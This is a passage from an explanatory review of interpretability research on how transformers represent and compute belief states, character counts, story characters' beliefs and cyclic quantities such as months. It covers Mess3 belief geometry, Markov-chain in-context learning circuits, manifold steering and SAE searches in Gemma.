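Models with one head performed worse in these cases and formed an incomplete belief-state fractal. With a second head, the geometry closely matched the correct one. A single layer with two heads was enough for near-optimal predictions on every version of Mess3 tested.

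A second head generally makes a model more capable, so the improvement alone would be weak evidence. The stronger evidence is that the two heads' output-value vectors pointed in opposite directions, and that subtracting one head's weighted attention from the other's gave the predicted alternating pattern. In this model, a property of the data determined how many heads the circuit needed.

The quantity 1 − 3x is an eigenvalue of the matrix that describes how Mess3's hidden states change, and the only one besides the 1 that every such matrix has. A process with several other eigenvalues would produce corrections whose parts fade at different rates, and Piotrowski and colleagues expect different heads to handle different parts. Their experiments cover only the Mess3 family, so the two-head case is the only test of this idea.

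### Where the match breaks down

The predicted fractal closely matches the intermediate activations only when α is between about 0.2 and 0.6. Outside this range, the overall structure stays similar, but the deviations gradually increase. Simplex also describes the match as imperfect and says it has a few leads on why.

One possible reason lies in the formula itself. In Mess3, α only stretches or flips the corrections, so the constrained update gives a fractal of the same shape for every α. Large corrections also push the sum outside the triangle, where it no longer represents probabilities. With x = 0.15, the formula gives valid probabilities for every context only if α is between about 0.18 and 0.63. With the values from the original belief-state experiment, x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, ten 1s in a row would give state B a "probability" of about 3.1. An MLP could in principle turn such numbers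 back into valid probabilities, so this does not settle why the models deviate.

The MLP is the larger gap in the explanation. It has to turn (0.13, 0.53, 0.35) into (0.17, 0.51, 0.32) and make a different adjustment for every other context. Piotrowski and colleagues show that it stretches some regions of the intermediate fractal and compresses others while keeping distinct regions apart. The theory gives the MLP's input and desired output, but the paper does not derive the transformation between them or identify the neurons responsible for it.

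The final activations also vary in more dimensions than the theory describes. A belief about three states varies in only two dimensions, but in the model with x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the first two principal components account for 77% of the variation after the MLP, and the third accounts for another 21%. Some of the extra variation could be information about position, or the model could represent the triangle in a slightly bent form.

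RRXOR, a process that emits two random bits followed by their XOR, is a harder case for the constrained update. Knowing a single earlier bit, such as the second-to-last token, does not change the belief about the current state, so the correction for every token except the current one is zero. The formula therefore predicts that attention to earlier tokens adds no useful information. Yet the transformers that Shai and colleagues trained on RRXOR represented its belief states, spread across four layers, so they must have combined tokens in a way that the one-layer formula leaves out.

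The version of the paper published at ICML in July 2025 extends the analysis to models with several layers. Piotrowski and colleagues report that in these models the first attention layer implements the constrained update and later layers refine the result. Their main analysis still concerns one-layer models.

More layers and more training may not lead to exact Bayesian beliefs either. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained four-layer transformers on Mess3 for much longer than Shai and colleagues had. In 16 models trained for 10 million steps, the error of a probe for the Bayesian belief fell steadily, roughly as a power law. In one model trained for 100 million steps, the error later rose and then seemed to level off.

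Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the model was converging on a representation slightly different from the Bayesian beliefs, one that a transformer of finite size can express. It would have passed close to the Bayesian beliefs on the way, which would explain why the error fell before rising. A toy model of this process, devised after the error had started to rise, correctly predicted that the error would level off, but a simple fit of the toy model did not match the measured curve. If the suggestion is right, a small probe error can come from a limit of the architecture as well as from incomplete training, and the Bayesian beliefs are not quite the right target for a full explanation.

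### Circuits that recognise a Markov chain

A two-layer transformer can do what the one-layer formula rules out, because its first layer can combine neighbouring tokens before the second layer adds up the results. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced circuits of this kind in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. In-context learning means that a model adapts its predictions to patterns in its input without changing its weights.

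Their training data came from Markov chains, processes in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. Each chain had ten possible tokens and its own randomly drawn table of probabilities. The researchers fixed a set of K chains before training, and each training sequence came from one of them. Nothing about the current state is hidden here, because the token is the state. What the model has to infer is which chain produced the sequence, so its belief state consists of the current token and a probability for each chain. The best prediction on the training data is

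P(next token) = Σ P(chain k | sequence) · P(next token | current token, chain k), over all K chains

A model can also ignore the K chains and count how often each token has followed the current one in the sequence so far. This strategy needs a longer sequence to become accurate, but it also works for chains the model has never seen. Cruder versions of both strategies use only the frequency of single tokens. The researchers compared the trained models with ideal predictors for all four strategies and found each strategy at some values of K and some stages of training.

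To find the circuit behind each strategy, they saved the vectors that each part of the model passes to later parts. They then replaced the vector on one connection at a time with its average over many sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. Models restricted to these circuits, with minor additions, kept much of their performance.

The counting strategy uses a statistical version of the induction heads in GPT-2 small. Such a head finds every earlier occurrence of the current token and averages the tokens that followed. If the current token is 7, and earlier in the sequence 3 followed 7 twice and 5 followed it once, the head gives 3 a probability of about two thirds and 5 a probability of about one third.

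The strategy of identifying the chain uses a circuit that Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. The first attention layer and the first MLP turn each neighbouring pair of tokens into a vector λ. The second attention layer averages these vectors across the sequence, and the second MLP combines the average, the task vector φ, with the current token to make a prediction:

φ = (1/n) · Σ λ(previous token, token), over the n pairs so far

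prediction = ψ(current token, φ)

The first MLP is essential because averaging any linear representation of the pairs would preserve only how often each token occurred, not which token followed which.

Adding up separate contributions works better here than in Mess3, for a reason that Bayes' rule makes clear. Suppose all chains are equally likely at the start. Apart from a term for the first token, the evidence about chain k is then

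log P(chain k | sequence) = Σ log P(token | previous token, chain k) + constant

where the constant is the same for all chains. This is an exact sum over pairs. It needs no memory of intermediate beliefs, because the chain stays the same throughout the sequence. In Mess3 the hidden state keeps changing, so what a token implies about the current state depends on the tokens around it, and a sum of separate contributions is only an approximation.

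Gibson and colleagues then tested what the task vector represents. Linear decoders recovered the probabilities of the different chains from it better than they recovered the frequencies of token pairs. When the researchers patched the task vector from a sequence generated by chain B into a sequence generated by chain A, the model's predictions followed chain B. Together, these results place something close to the belief state at a known point in a traced circuit and show that the rest of the circuit uses it.

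In the February 2025 version of the Mess3 study, Piotrowski and colleagues compared predicted weights and activations with real ones and retrained models with a different number of heads, but did not swap one belief for another inside a model. Their theory predicts the contents of the circuit in more detail, because it gives the direction and relative length of each output-value vector in advance, while the functions λ and ψ in the task recognition head are whatever the two MLPs learned. Neither study explains how an MLP performs its part of the computation.

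### The same belief, different mechanisms

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) compares a transformer with Mamba, which has no attention and instead carries a running state whose updates depend on each new token. On a task based on an HMM, the two models predicted about equally well, and the activations in both formed clusters matching the corners of the belief simplex. The constrained update is derived from how attention works, so it could not explain the beliefs in Mamba.

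Even within one architecture, the data and the length of training affect which circuit a model uses. In the Markov chain experiments, models trained on fewer than about 94 chains learned to identify the chain. Models trained on more chains first developed the induction head, and many later switched to identifying the chain, which gives lower loss on the training data. Gibson and colleagues estimate that the switch stops happening above roughly 7,000 chains, where the model can no longer store and retrieve that many probability tables.

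Identifying the chain is the best strategy for any finite set of training chains, so a theory of optimal prediction cannot explain why the induction head ever forms first. Gibson and colleagues attribute this to a race between memorisation and the induction head. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, while forming an induction head takes about the same time. Whichever circuit starts to predict well first receives more of the training signal, which holds the other back. Slowing the induction head's learning roughly doubled the threshold of 94. Speeding up memorisation instead, by giving the second MLP the identity of the active chain, raised the threshold about tenfold.

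The induction head appears suddenly because it has two parts that are almost useless without each other. One records the previous token and the other searches for matches. When both are near zero, strengthening either one alone barely reduces the loss. But in randomly drawn chains, the next token is slightly more likely than average to repeat the token before the current one, so attending to the previous token already helps a little. A similar weak correlation strengthens the matching part. Both parts grow slowly until they start to work together, and then the loss drops sharply.

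The researchers tested this account on a simplified transformer with eight main parameters. They removed the first correlation by resampling the second-to-last token in each sequence. As their equations predicted, attention to the previous token then grew with the square of training time instead of linearly. The equations do not cover the more complex optimisers and position encodings that larger models use. Still, they address why training arrives at a particular circuit, a question that Piotrowski and colleagues leave open for Mess3.

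Knowing a circuit's connections is not enough to determine what it represents, either. Gibson and colleagues built a minimal version of the task recognition head that cannot form an induction head. When trained on a few chains, it learned to tell them apart but did poorly on new ones. When trained on very many chains, with a task vector large enough to hold a full table of transition probabilities, it predicted new chains about as well as the counting strategy does. In both cases the circuit encodes pairs, averages them and decodes the average, so tracing these connections alone would not show whether the average represents a belief about known chains or a table of transition frequencies.

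Work on additional layers is at an earlier stage. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) offers a theory of when several layers do better than one in models that must infer a hidden linear rule from examples. It compares a single wide layer with several narrow ones, under a limit on the total information that the examples can pass to one another. In effect, each layer takes some measurements of the hidden rule. A single layer's measurements are all fixed in advance, whereas later measurements in a deeper model can depend on earlier results.

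This flexibility does not help when, for example, the possible rules follow a Gaussian distribution, because the uncertainty that remains after a measurement is the same whatever its result, so one layer does just as well. It helps when the rule corresponds to a path through a branching tree. A tree with five levels of branching has 31 branching points, but only five lie on any one path, and a deep model can check them in order. Raj and Reddy found this strategy in trained models with a simplified form of attention, and showed by patching that the intermediate representations control what later layers collect. Later layers might refine the constrained beliefs in Mess3 in a similar way, but the theory assumes a rule that stays fixed throughout the context, while the hidden state in Mess3 can change at every token.

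## Joining representation and mechanism in large language models

Researchers could calculate in advance what a good predictor had to represent for Mess3 and the Markov chains, but they cannot do this for ordinary text. They have therefore studied how parts of a large language model use a representation by choosing narrow tasks where they can calculate the relevant quantities, such as the length of a line or the number of a month.

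### Counting characters in a line

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To predict the next line break in such a text, a model needs the number of characters already in the current line, the maximum line width and the length of the next word. The input contains none of these numbers, because tokens don't come labelled with their length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks. They removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model usually predicted the breaks correctly.

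The researchers averaged the activations in an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a curve that twists through six dimensions, which account for 95% of the variation among them. This curve is a simple example of a manifold, a smooth curve or surface inside a larger space, and each position on it corresponds to a character count. Ten features from a learned dictionary cover overlapping stretches of the curve. For example, one responds to counts of about 35 to 55 and another to about 45 to 65.

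A linear probe also predicts the count very well (R² = 0.985), but that result alone does not show that the model stores the count along a straight line.

To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers took a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long and whose next word, "aluminum", would not fit. Within the six dimensions, in three early layers, they subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count. This was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. Deleting those dimensions greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

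The model stores the line width at the line-break tokens, on a similar curve. Attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads compare the two. A simplified version, with both numbers on one circle, shows how:

count i → (cos ωi, sin ωi)

width k → (cos ωk, sin ωk)

Here ω is the angle between neighbouring numbers. If the head first rotates the count by ε steps, the dot product that determines its attention is

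cos(ω(k − i − ε))

The dot product is largest when k − i = ε, so the head attends most strongly to the line-break token when ε characters remain, whatever the line width. If i and k were represented by single numbers instead of points on circles, the dot product would be proportional to i · k, which does not peak at any particular difference. Haiku's curve is more complicated than a circle, but a sum of circular components describes it almost as well as the best possible description of the same size. The extra components make the peak sharper.

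Haiku uses sets of about three boundary heads, each with a different ε, because a single head's output is similar with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. The summed output of a set distinguishes all the values that matter. Later layers hold the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, the boundary the researchers calculated ranked a place with a line break above a place without one 91% of the time.

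They also traced where the count comes from. Several heads in the first layer attend to the previous line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spread their attention over recent tokens. This gives each head a rough estimate of the number of tokens, which it converts to characters at about four per token and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added together. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across two layers reach 0.97.

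The best evidence for this account is that the researchers used it to predict a failure. They noticed that some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. When they inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line, the model no longer predicted the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols, and many of these also drew the heads' attention away from the line breaks.

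The geometry carries over to other tasks and models only in part. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, examined bracket depth, indentation, table positions and number size in three small open models. Bracket depth and table columns varied mainly along one dimension, which is closer to a straight line than to Haiku's six-dimensional curve. Number size formed no orderly curve. In one model, Qwen3-4B, attention heads strongly rearranged the points for indentation but kept them in order, as Haiku's heads do for character counts. The heads that rearranged the points for number size scrambled their order. Bassi and Tomar measured how their interventions affected probes but did not test whether the model's output changed.

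### Tracking what story characters believe

The word "belief" has so far meant a probability distribution over the hidden states of the source of a text. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, use it in the everyday sense, for what a character in a story takes to be true. The two can differ completely. For example, a model can assign all its probability to states in which Carla thinks a cup contains coffee and is wrong. A belief state for the same story would cover everything that affects how the text continues, and Carla's opinion would be a small part of it. Prakash and colleagues did not measure such a distribution.

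Their stories have two characters who each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one character believes a container holds, and should answer "unknown" if that character could not have seen it filled. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 80 cases that it answered correctly. The researchers also tested a larger Llama model and a smaller Qwen model.

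The representation is an ordering ID, which records whether a character, an object or a drink came first or second in the story. At the word "coffee", the model stores the IDs for Carla, the cup and the drink, which are all "second".

The mechanism is a lookback, in which the model puts one copy of an ID (the address) next to some information (the payload) and another copy (the pointer) where the information will be needed later. An attention head matches the pointer to the address and brings the payload forward. When the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains, a first lookback uses the IDs for Carla and the cup to retrieve "second drink". Another lookback then uses "second drink" to retrieve the word "coffee".

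The researchers wrote this procedure as a small program, swapped activations inside the model and checked whether each swap changed the answer as it would in the program. In their most convincing test, they took the activation at the final token of a second story, in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and copied it into the original story. When they copied it at layer 56 or later, the answer became "tea" in all 80 cases, so the activation already held the word by then. When they copied it at any layer from 34 to 52, the answer became "beer", which is wrong in both stories. This matches the program, because at those layers the activation holds "first drink" rather than the word "tea", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

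Similar swaps showed where the earlier steps happen. The words for characters and objects carry their IDs in layers 20 to 34, and the copies of those IDs at the drink words have their strongest effect in layers 33 to 38.

Another lookback handles sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." The researchers took stories in which a character could not see the other's actions and patched in activations from versions where the character could. Up to layer 23, patching the sentence about visibility was enough to change the answer from "unknown" to the drink. After layer 31, patching the question and answer tokens was enough. Between those layers, they had to patch both. A lookback would explain this, since it fails if only the pointer or only the address changes.

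Prakash and colleagues suggest that a model learns this arrangement because it reads the story before the question, which makes storing information for later retrieval more practical than working out the answer to every possible question in advance. The theory of belief states allows this, since a transformer can attend to earlier tokens.

### Adding months

Llama-3.1-8B answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8, although it represents the months on a circle. Feucht and colleagues established this by finding where the model combines the two numbers. They searched each layer for a small subspace where swapping the contents between two prompts changes the answer in the expected way. At the last token, the month and the number of steps are both available just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after the MLP, swapping them has much less effect, and the model has begun to compute the answer.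 They ran the search separately for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, and found the same layer each time.

Probes find the circle of months before this step, at the word "August". They find it again afterward at the last token, from about layers 22 to 25, once the model has started turning the sum back into a month. Layer 18 also has circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers.

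When the researchers patched the activations for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". For months, such patches produced the expected answer about as often as the model answers correctly without them. The researchers also patched activations from month questions that the model had answered wrongly into ordinary addition prompts. In 63% of these patches, the model gave the correct sum, which would be 30 for "twenty months after October", a question it gets wrong. In these cases the model could add but not convert the result to a month.

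Most of the addition depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while keeping them and setting all the others in that MLP to zero left accuracy at 86%. The neurons fall into groups, one for each period. Within a group, each neuron adds an arrow in the plane of that group's circle, and the sum of these arrows points to the right answer. For "four hours after 18:00", the groups with periods 10 and 5 both point to 2, which is the remainder when 22 is divided by either number.

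The neurons can also perform the multiplication that adding two angles requires, because each one multiplies two numbers that it computes from its input. In about 17 of the 28, one of these numbers depends on the starting month, day or hour and the other on how many steps to add. The short periods help the model separate neighbouring answers. Removing only the two neurons with period 2, which distinguish odd from even, moved probability from the right month to the months on either side.

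To show that the circles affect the answer, researchers trained probes on ordinary sums and used them to set the angles in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers moved to the intended values, but only when they made the circles ten times larger than normal, so other information in the activations probably also matters.

### Whether the shape gives away the procedure

Someone guessing from the circle of months how Llama adds them would have correctly inferred a rotation, but on the wrong circle and in the wrong layers. Feucht and colleagues found the right circles only after using swaps to identify which layer to examine.

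In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the curve is hardly relevant. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. Its activations for the numbers lie on a curve, but the researchers could control the answer by moving activations along straight lines. A single attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, whatever its value, and the model adds the two:

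x = v₁ · f₁(y₁) + v₂ · f₂(y₂)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular directions, and each function f turns a number into a distance along its direction. Six neurons in the next MLP respond to particular ranges of the two numbers, and some of them compare the numbers within a range. Six neurons in the following layer combine the results to determine which number is larger.

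As in the story experiments, the model passes on a position rather than a value. Patching activations from the pair (60, 10) into a prompt with (3, 10) made the model answer 3. The patched activations encoded that the first number was larger, so the model read the first number from its own prompt.

Hindupur and colleagues show that these directions are sufficient to change the answer. They do not claim that the directions are necessary, since the model may have other ways to compare numbers.

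Unlike Qwen, Haiku needs curves to compare two numbers in the counting study, probably because the comparison takes place in a different part of the model. Haiku's boundary heads compare the count with the width inside the attention calculation, where two straight lines would give only a product. Qwen first brings both numbers to the same position, where neurons compare them, and straight lines are enough for that. Haiku does something similar in its last step, when it checks whether the next word fits. The same curve could therefore serve either procedure, so a researcher could not tell from a picture of it which one the model uses.

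### Steering along a curve

A curve may help people control a model's output even when it can't be used to explain how the model computes that output. Ordinary steering moves activations in a straight line. If the days of the week lie on a circle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes through the inside of the circle, where the model's activations don't normally lie.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path in Llama-3.1-8B. They used questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" For each answer they averaged the activations in layer 28 over all questions with that answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved from one answer to another, either along the curve or in a straight line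 from h₀ to h₁:

h(t) = (1 − t) · h₀ + t · h₁

They replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along each path and recorded the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. Probability shifted from each day to the next in order along the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. Near the middle of the line, unrelated words were sometimes more likely than any single day.

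To measure this, the researchers fitted a second curve to the distributions that the model produces without intervention. The distance between a steered distribution p and a natural one q is

d(p, q) = −log Σ √(p_i · q_i), over all answers i

which is zero if they are identical. The score for a path adds up the distance to the nearest natural distribution along its whole length, so a low score means that the outputs stay close to normal. On average, the straight path scored 2.8 times as high as the curved one.

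The researchers also worked backwards from the outputs, choosing a smooth sequence of natural distributions and searching for activations that would produce it. They then measured how closely the resulting path followed the curve and how closely it followed a straight line.

| Task | Score, curved path | Score, straight path | Fit to the curve, path found from outputs (R²) | Fit to the curve, straight path (R²) |
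|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The scores partly reflect how the curve was made. It passes through the average activation for each answer, so a path along it from Monday to Thursday goes through the normal activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, where one would expect the model to answer "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". The backward search is better evidence because it starts from the outputs, but the researchers confined it to 32 of the dimensions in which they had fitted the curve, which makes some agreement more likely.

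Curved steering also worked on a structure the model had just learned. The researchers gave it a long sequence of words generated by a random walk on a five-by-five grid, with one word for each square. They fitted a surface to the activations and could then move the model's predictions vertically or horizontally on the grid without changing the position along the other axis.

Curved steering has an advantage only at the values between the endpoints. Both paths start and end at the same activations, so the curve doesn't help if the goal is only to turn "Monday" into "Thursday". *PersonaManifold* (2026), which applies curved steering to a model's personas, also found that the two paths nearly coincide where the surface is almost flat.

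The curve also requires researchers to label the activations and know the order of the answers, including whether the last leads back to the first, and they often lack this knowledge. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this requirement on the same four tasks by training a network to learn the geometry from differences between the model's outputs. Their method made the target answer 1.4 to 5.7 times as probable as the better of the two older methods did. Its paths stayed closer to natural outputs for weekdays and months but strayed further for letters and ages, which have many more possible answers. Knowing the order in advance seems to matter more as the number of answers grows.

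Feucht and colleagues found that the same model, Llama, adds at layer 18 and that the circle for the answer appears at the last token a few layers later. Steering at layer 28 therefore changes an answer that the model has largely worked out. The success of curved steering shows that the last layers respond to the circle in an orderly way, but it does not show how the model arrived at a point on it. Wurgaft and colleagues list steering intermediate quantities as future work.

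### What each approach needed from the other

The Anthropic researchers first tried to understand line breaking with probes and patching alone, and made little progress. They did not know that they had to distinguish the character count from the line width, or that the model stores the width only at line breaks, and their first probes assumed a linear representation. An attribution graph then showed which features and heads were involved, but dozens of the features seemed to be vaguely about line breaks. Their roles became clear only when the researchers tested them on text with known line widths. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which repeated the setup on open models, likewise found that automatic labels often miss what such features do.

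The curve made the mechanism much easier to understand. Gurnee and colleagues could describe the boundary heads in one sentence, as rotating one curve against another, instead of giving a long list of interactions between pairs of features, which would also have been correct. The rotation also led them to predict that there had to be more boundary heads than the first one they found.

| Study | Starting point | Contribution from the other side | Still unexplained |
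|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Mechanism: features and heads in an attribution graph | The curves, which show what the heads compute | How the model settles on one width after lines of different lengths; next words made of several tokens |
| Prakash and colleagues | Mechanism: a proposed procedure | Ordering IDs, already known from earlier work | What exactly the lookback for visibility retrieves |
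| Feucht and colleagues | Representation: the circle of months | Swaps that located the addition, and the 28 neurons | How the model turns 14 into February |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Representation: curves through average activations | Very little, since the layers after the intervention remain a black box | Which parts read the curve, and how earlier layers produce it |

The lookback study is the hardest to classify. Its first experiments only traced which tokens affect the answer and in which layers. The researchers then proposed a procedure and looked for its variables in the activations. The results are consistent with the visibility lookback retrieving an ordering ID for the character being watched, but in stories with two characters, other contents would produce the same answers.

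Studying only a model's representations can leave several possible explanations of the mechanism that produces them. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of the geometry of arithmetic in language models, does not identify the neurons or attention connections that produce the shapes it finds. It treats both circular components and collections of rule-of-thumb neurons as possible sources of the same geometry.

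All four main studies rely on quantities that researchers can label in advance: a count, a place in a list, a month or an age. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their geometric method is straightforward only for known, continuous variables like these. They had no curve for the part of the task that depends on meaning, predicting that the next word is "aluminum", and relied on the features alone.

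## Do models trained on ordinary text hold belief states?

Nobody knows the hidden Markov model (HMM) behind ordinary text, so researchers have no correct beliefs to fit a probe to.

Labelling the text would solve only part of the problem. Suppose annotators mark every sentence as formal or informal. The labels give the hidden state, but a belief is the probability a good reader would assign to each state partway through a sentence. Calculating it also requires knowing how often writers switch between the two registers and how likely each next word is in each. Register also may not be one of the states that matter for prediction.

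In July 2025, Simplex reported that it was working to apply its theory to large language models. Researchers have since tried to work around the missing ground truth by searching a model for shapes that look like beliefs, planting a hidden variable in text, giving pretrained models artificial data, and asking a model for its own opinion.

### Searching Gemma for triangles

A belief about three states should appear as a triangle (a three-cornered simplex) in some part of the activations. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's open model Gemma-2-9B for simplexes without deciding in advance what their corners should mean.

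The search used a public sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16,384 features for layer 20. Levinson clustered features whose directions lie close to the same low-dimensional subspace, then took the part of the activation that each cluster contributes on web text. A network called AANet learned to describe every such point as a mixture of a few extreme points. With three extreme points, the mixture consists of three weights:

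w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1, with no weight below zero

These weights, called barycentric coordinates, have the same form as a probability distribution over three states. They are not evidence of a belief, because AANet is built to produce such weights from any data.

Levinson kept 13 candidate clusters that were well described by three or four extreme points. Three "null" clusters, made by grouping the features at random, passed the same screening. Levinson also tested the method on a small transformer trained on five artificial processes at once. This produced a separate cluster for each process, but how well the clusters matched the correct beliefs varied widely (R² from 0.31 to 0.89).

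Features can form a triangle without encoding a belief. Suppose one feature responds to legal text, another to recipes and a third to program code, and any two are rarely active together. Their activations extend towards three corners, so a triangle fits them, but a point's position in the triangle adds no information beyond the one active feature. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact, because the features cover different regions of the data like tiles.

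If the coordinates describe a real mixture, together they should predict the model's output better than any single feature does. Levinson tested this on the 50 tokens whose probabilities varied most, comparing a linear model based on the coordinates with one based on the best single feature. Three candidates passed on samples near the corners, four passed on samples from the interior, and two passed on both.

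The paper's text reports that no null cluster passed either test. The caption of the results table says that one passed on interior samples, but the table gives all three null clusters a p-value of 1.00 there, so the caption appears to be a mistake.

Levinson treats five against zero as the central result, but three null clusters are too few for a firm comparison. If 5 of 16 clusters pass, three chosen at random will all be failures 29% of the time. The test is also lenient because it compares coordinates that contain at least two independent numbers with the best single feature, which contains only one. Two features that carry different information could together beat either one alone without encoding a mixture. Levinson raises a similar possibility for the cluster with the strongest result, whose 26 features may capture several overlapping distinctions. A stricter test would compare the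 coordinates with the best two or three features together.

Steering gave weaker evidence. Levinson pushed the activations towards a chosen corner, and another language model judged whether the continuation matched that corner's description. The null clusters scored between 0.150 and 0.358, and the eight candidates tested scored between 0.118 and 0.419. Only one candidate beat the best null cluster. It was also the only steered candidate that had passed a prediction test, but this is limited evidence that the two results are linked, because the other four that had passed were never steered. They were left out because the judging model could not match ordinary text to their corners' descriptions reliably enough.

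The best-scoring cluster seems to encode grammatical person, as a triangle with corners for third-person, first-person and second-person text. Steering worked mainly between the third-person and first-person corners. In the triangle's interior, the coordinates predicted nothing (an average R² of −0.003, compared with 0.093 for the best feature). This seriously weakens the belief interpretation, because the interior is where the model would be uncertain. A model that only distinguishes "I" from "they" could produce the same results. Levinson presents the findings as preliminary and does not claim to have confirmed that Gemma tracks beliefs.

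### Planting a hidden variable

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) generated text from a known sequence of hidden states. Jerpelea used an open model, Gemma-2-2B, to write 400,000 short documents, steering it at every token along one of eight unrelated SAE features. The active feature is the hidden state, and the eight states form a ring. At each token, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.95 and otherwise moves to one of the two neighbouring states, so a state lasts about 20 tokens on average. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter student model on the text alone.

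Steering affects later tokens only through the text it produces, so each token depends only on the visible text and the current state. The correct belief therefore follows from the same kind of update as in Mess3, except that the probability of a token in each state comes from Gemma steered along that state's feature. Anyone who can run Gemma under all eight kinds of steering can calculate the belief exactly, whereas the student has to learn everything from the documents.

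A linear probe on the student's best layer accounted for about half of the variation in the correct beliefs (R² = 0.49). The state the probe rated most probable was the true one 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the optimal observer and an expected 12.5% for guessing.

Jerpelea also trained a control student on text with the same eight features but no ring, where the state could jump to any other with equal probability. The same kind of probe reached an R² of 0.41 on it, so most of the fit does not depend on the ring. The fit is still not spurious, because tracking the active feature also helps the control student predict its text. The gap of 0.08 probably reflects the benefit of information about which states can follow which. Consistent with this, the two students did equally well on the part of each document before the first switch, where that information hardly helps. A student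 trained on unsteered text did much worse.

This is the best evidence so far that a transformer can track a hidden variable through natural-looking text. The result may not hold for variables that nobody deliberately built into the text. The test also does not separate the belief from the next-token probabilities, which was the weakness of the original Mess3 result.

### The geometry of beliefs and the geometry of concepts

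Each context gives Jerpelea's student a belief, a point in a simplex with eight corners. Jerpelea also asked how the student arranges the eight states relative to one another, which takes only one point per state. The arrangement of the possible beliefs is called belief geometry, and the arrangement of the states is called concept geometry.

Llama-3.1-8B places the months on a circle, which is an example of concept geometry. August and February lie on opposite sides, so a model that represented uncertainty between them by averaging their positions would produce a point at the centre. Uncertainty between May and November would produce the same point. In a simplex with twelve corners, one for each month, the two cases would have different points.

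Belief-state theory does not specify where the corners of the simplex should lie in a network's activations. A linear probe cannot reveal their positions either, because it can stretch and shear the activations to fit the theory.

Jerpelea averaged the student's activations over all tokens in each state. In layers 9 to 11, the eight averages formed a ring in the correct order along the two directions in which they varied most. But memory of recent text could produce this ring even if the model did not otherwise arrange the states in any order. Just after a switch from state 2 to state 3, the activations may still carry traces of state 2. The previous state is always a neighbour on the ring, so these traces would shift each state's average towards those of its two neighbours.

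To remove this effect, Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first switch in each document. The ring then disappeared from the two main directions. Jerpelea next searched the whole activation space for directions u and v such that the average for state i is roughly

u · cos(2πi/8) + v · sin(2πi/8)

The best fit explained 38% of the variation among the averages. Eight states can form a ring in 2,520 different orders, and the true order fitted best. For both control students, the true order ranked near the middle.

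The ring is weak, however. For any eight points, the average fit over all orders is exactly 2/7, or about 29%. Jerpelea suggests that the ring is weak because the planted variable matters little compared with everything else in the text.

Beliefs could also explain the remaining ring. Even before the first switch, the student's input doesn't rule out that the state has just changed, so in state 3 the student should keep some probability on states 2 and 4. Averages of such beliefs would also form a ring. Fitting the same circle to the optimal observer's beliefs on the same tokens would show how much of the 38% these beliefs explain.

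*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) reports that the memory effect also occurs in a pretrained model. Llama-3.1-8B read sequences of words generated by random walks on a four-by-four grid, so each word was a grid neighbour of the one before it. The average activations for the 16 words gradually came to resemble the grid. Park and colleagues had earlier concluded that this reorganisation allows the model to predict valid steps. The newer paper attributes the grid to attention heads that copy the previous word, and so mix each word with a neighbour. Giving each word a random vector and adding the average of its neighbours' vectors was enough to reproduce the grid.

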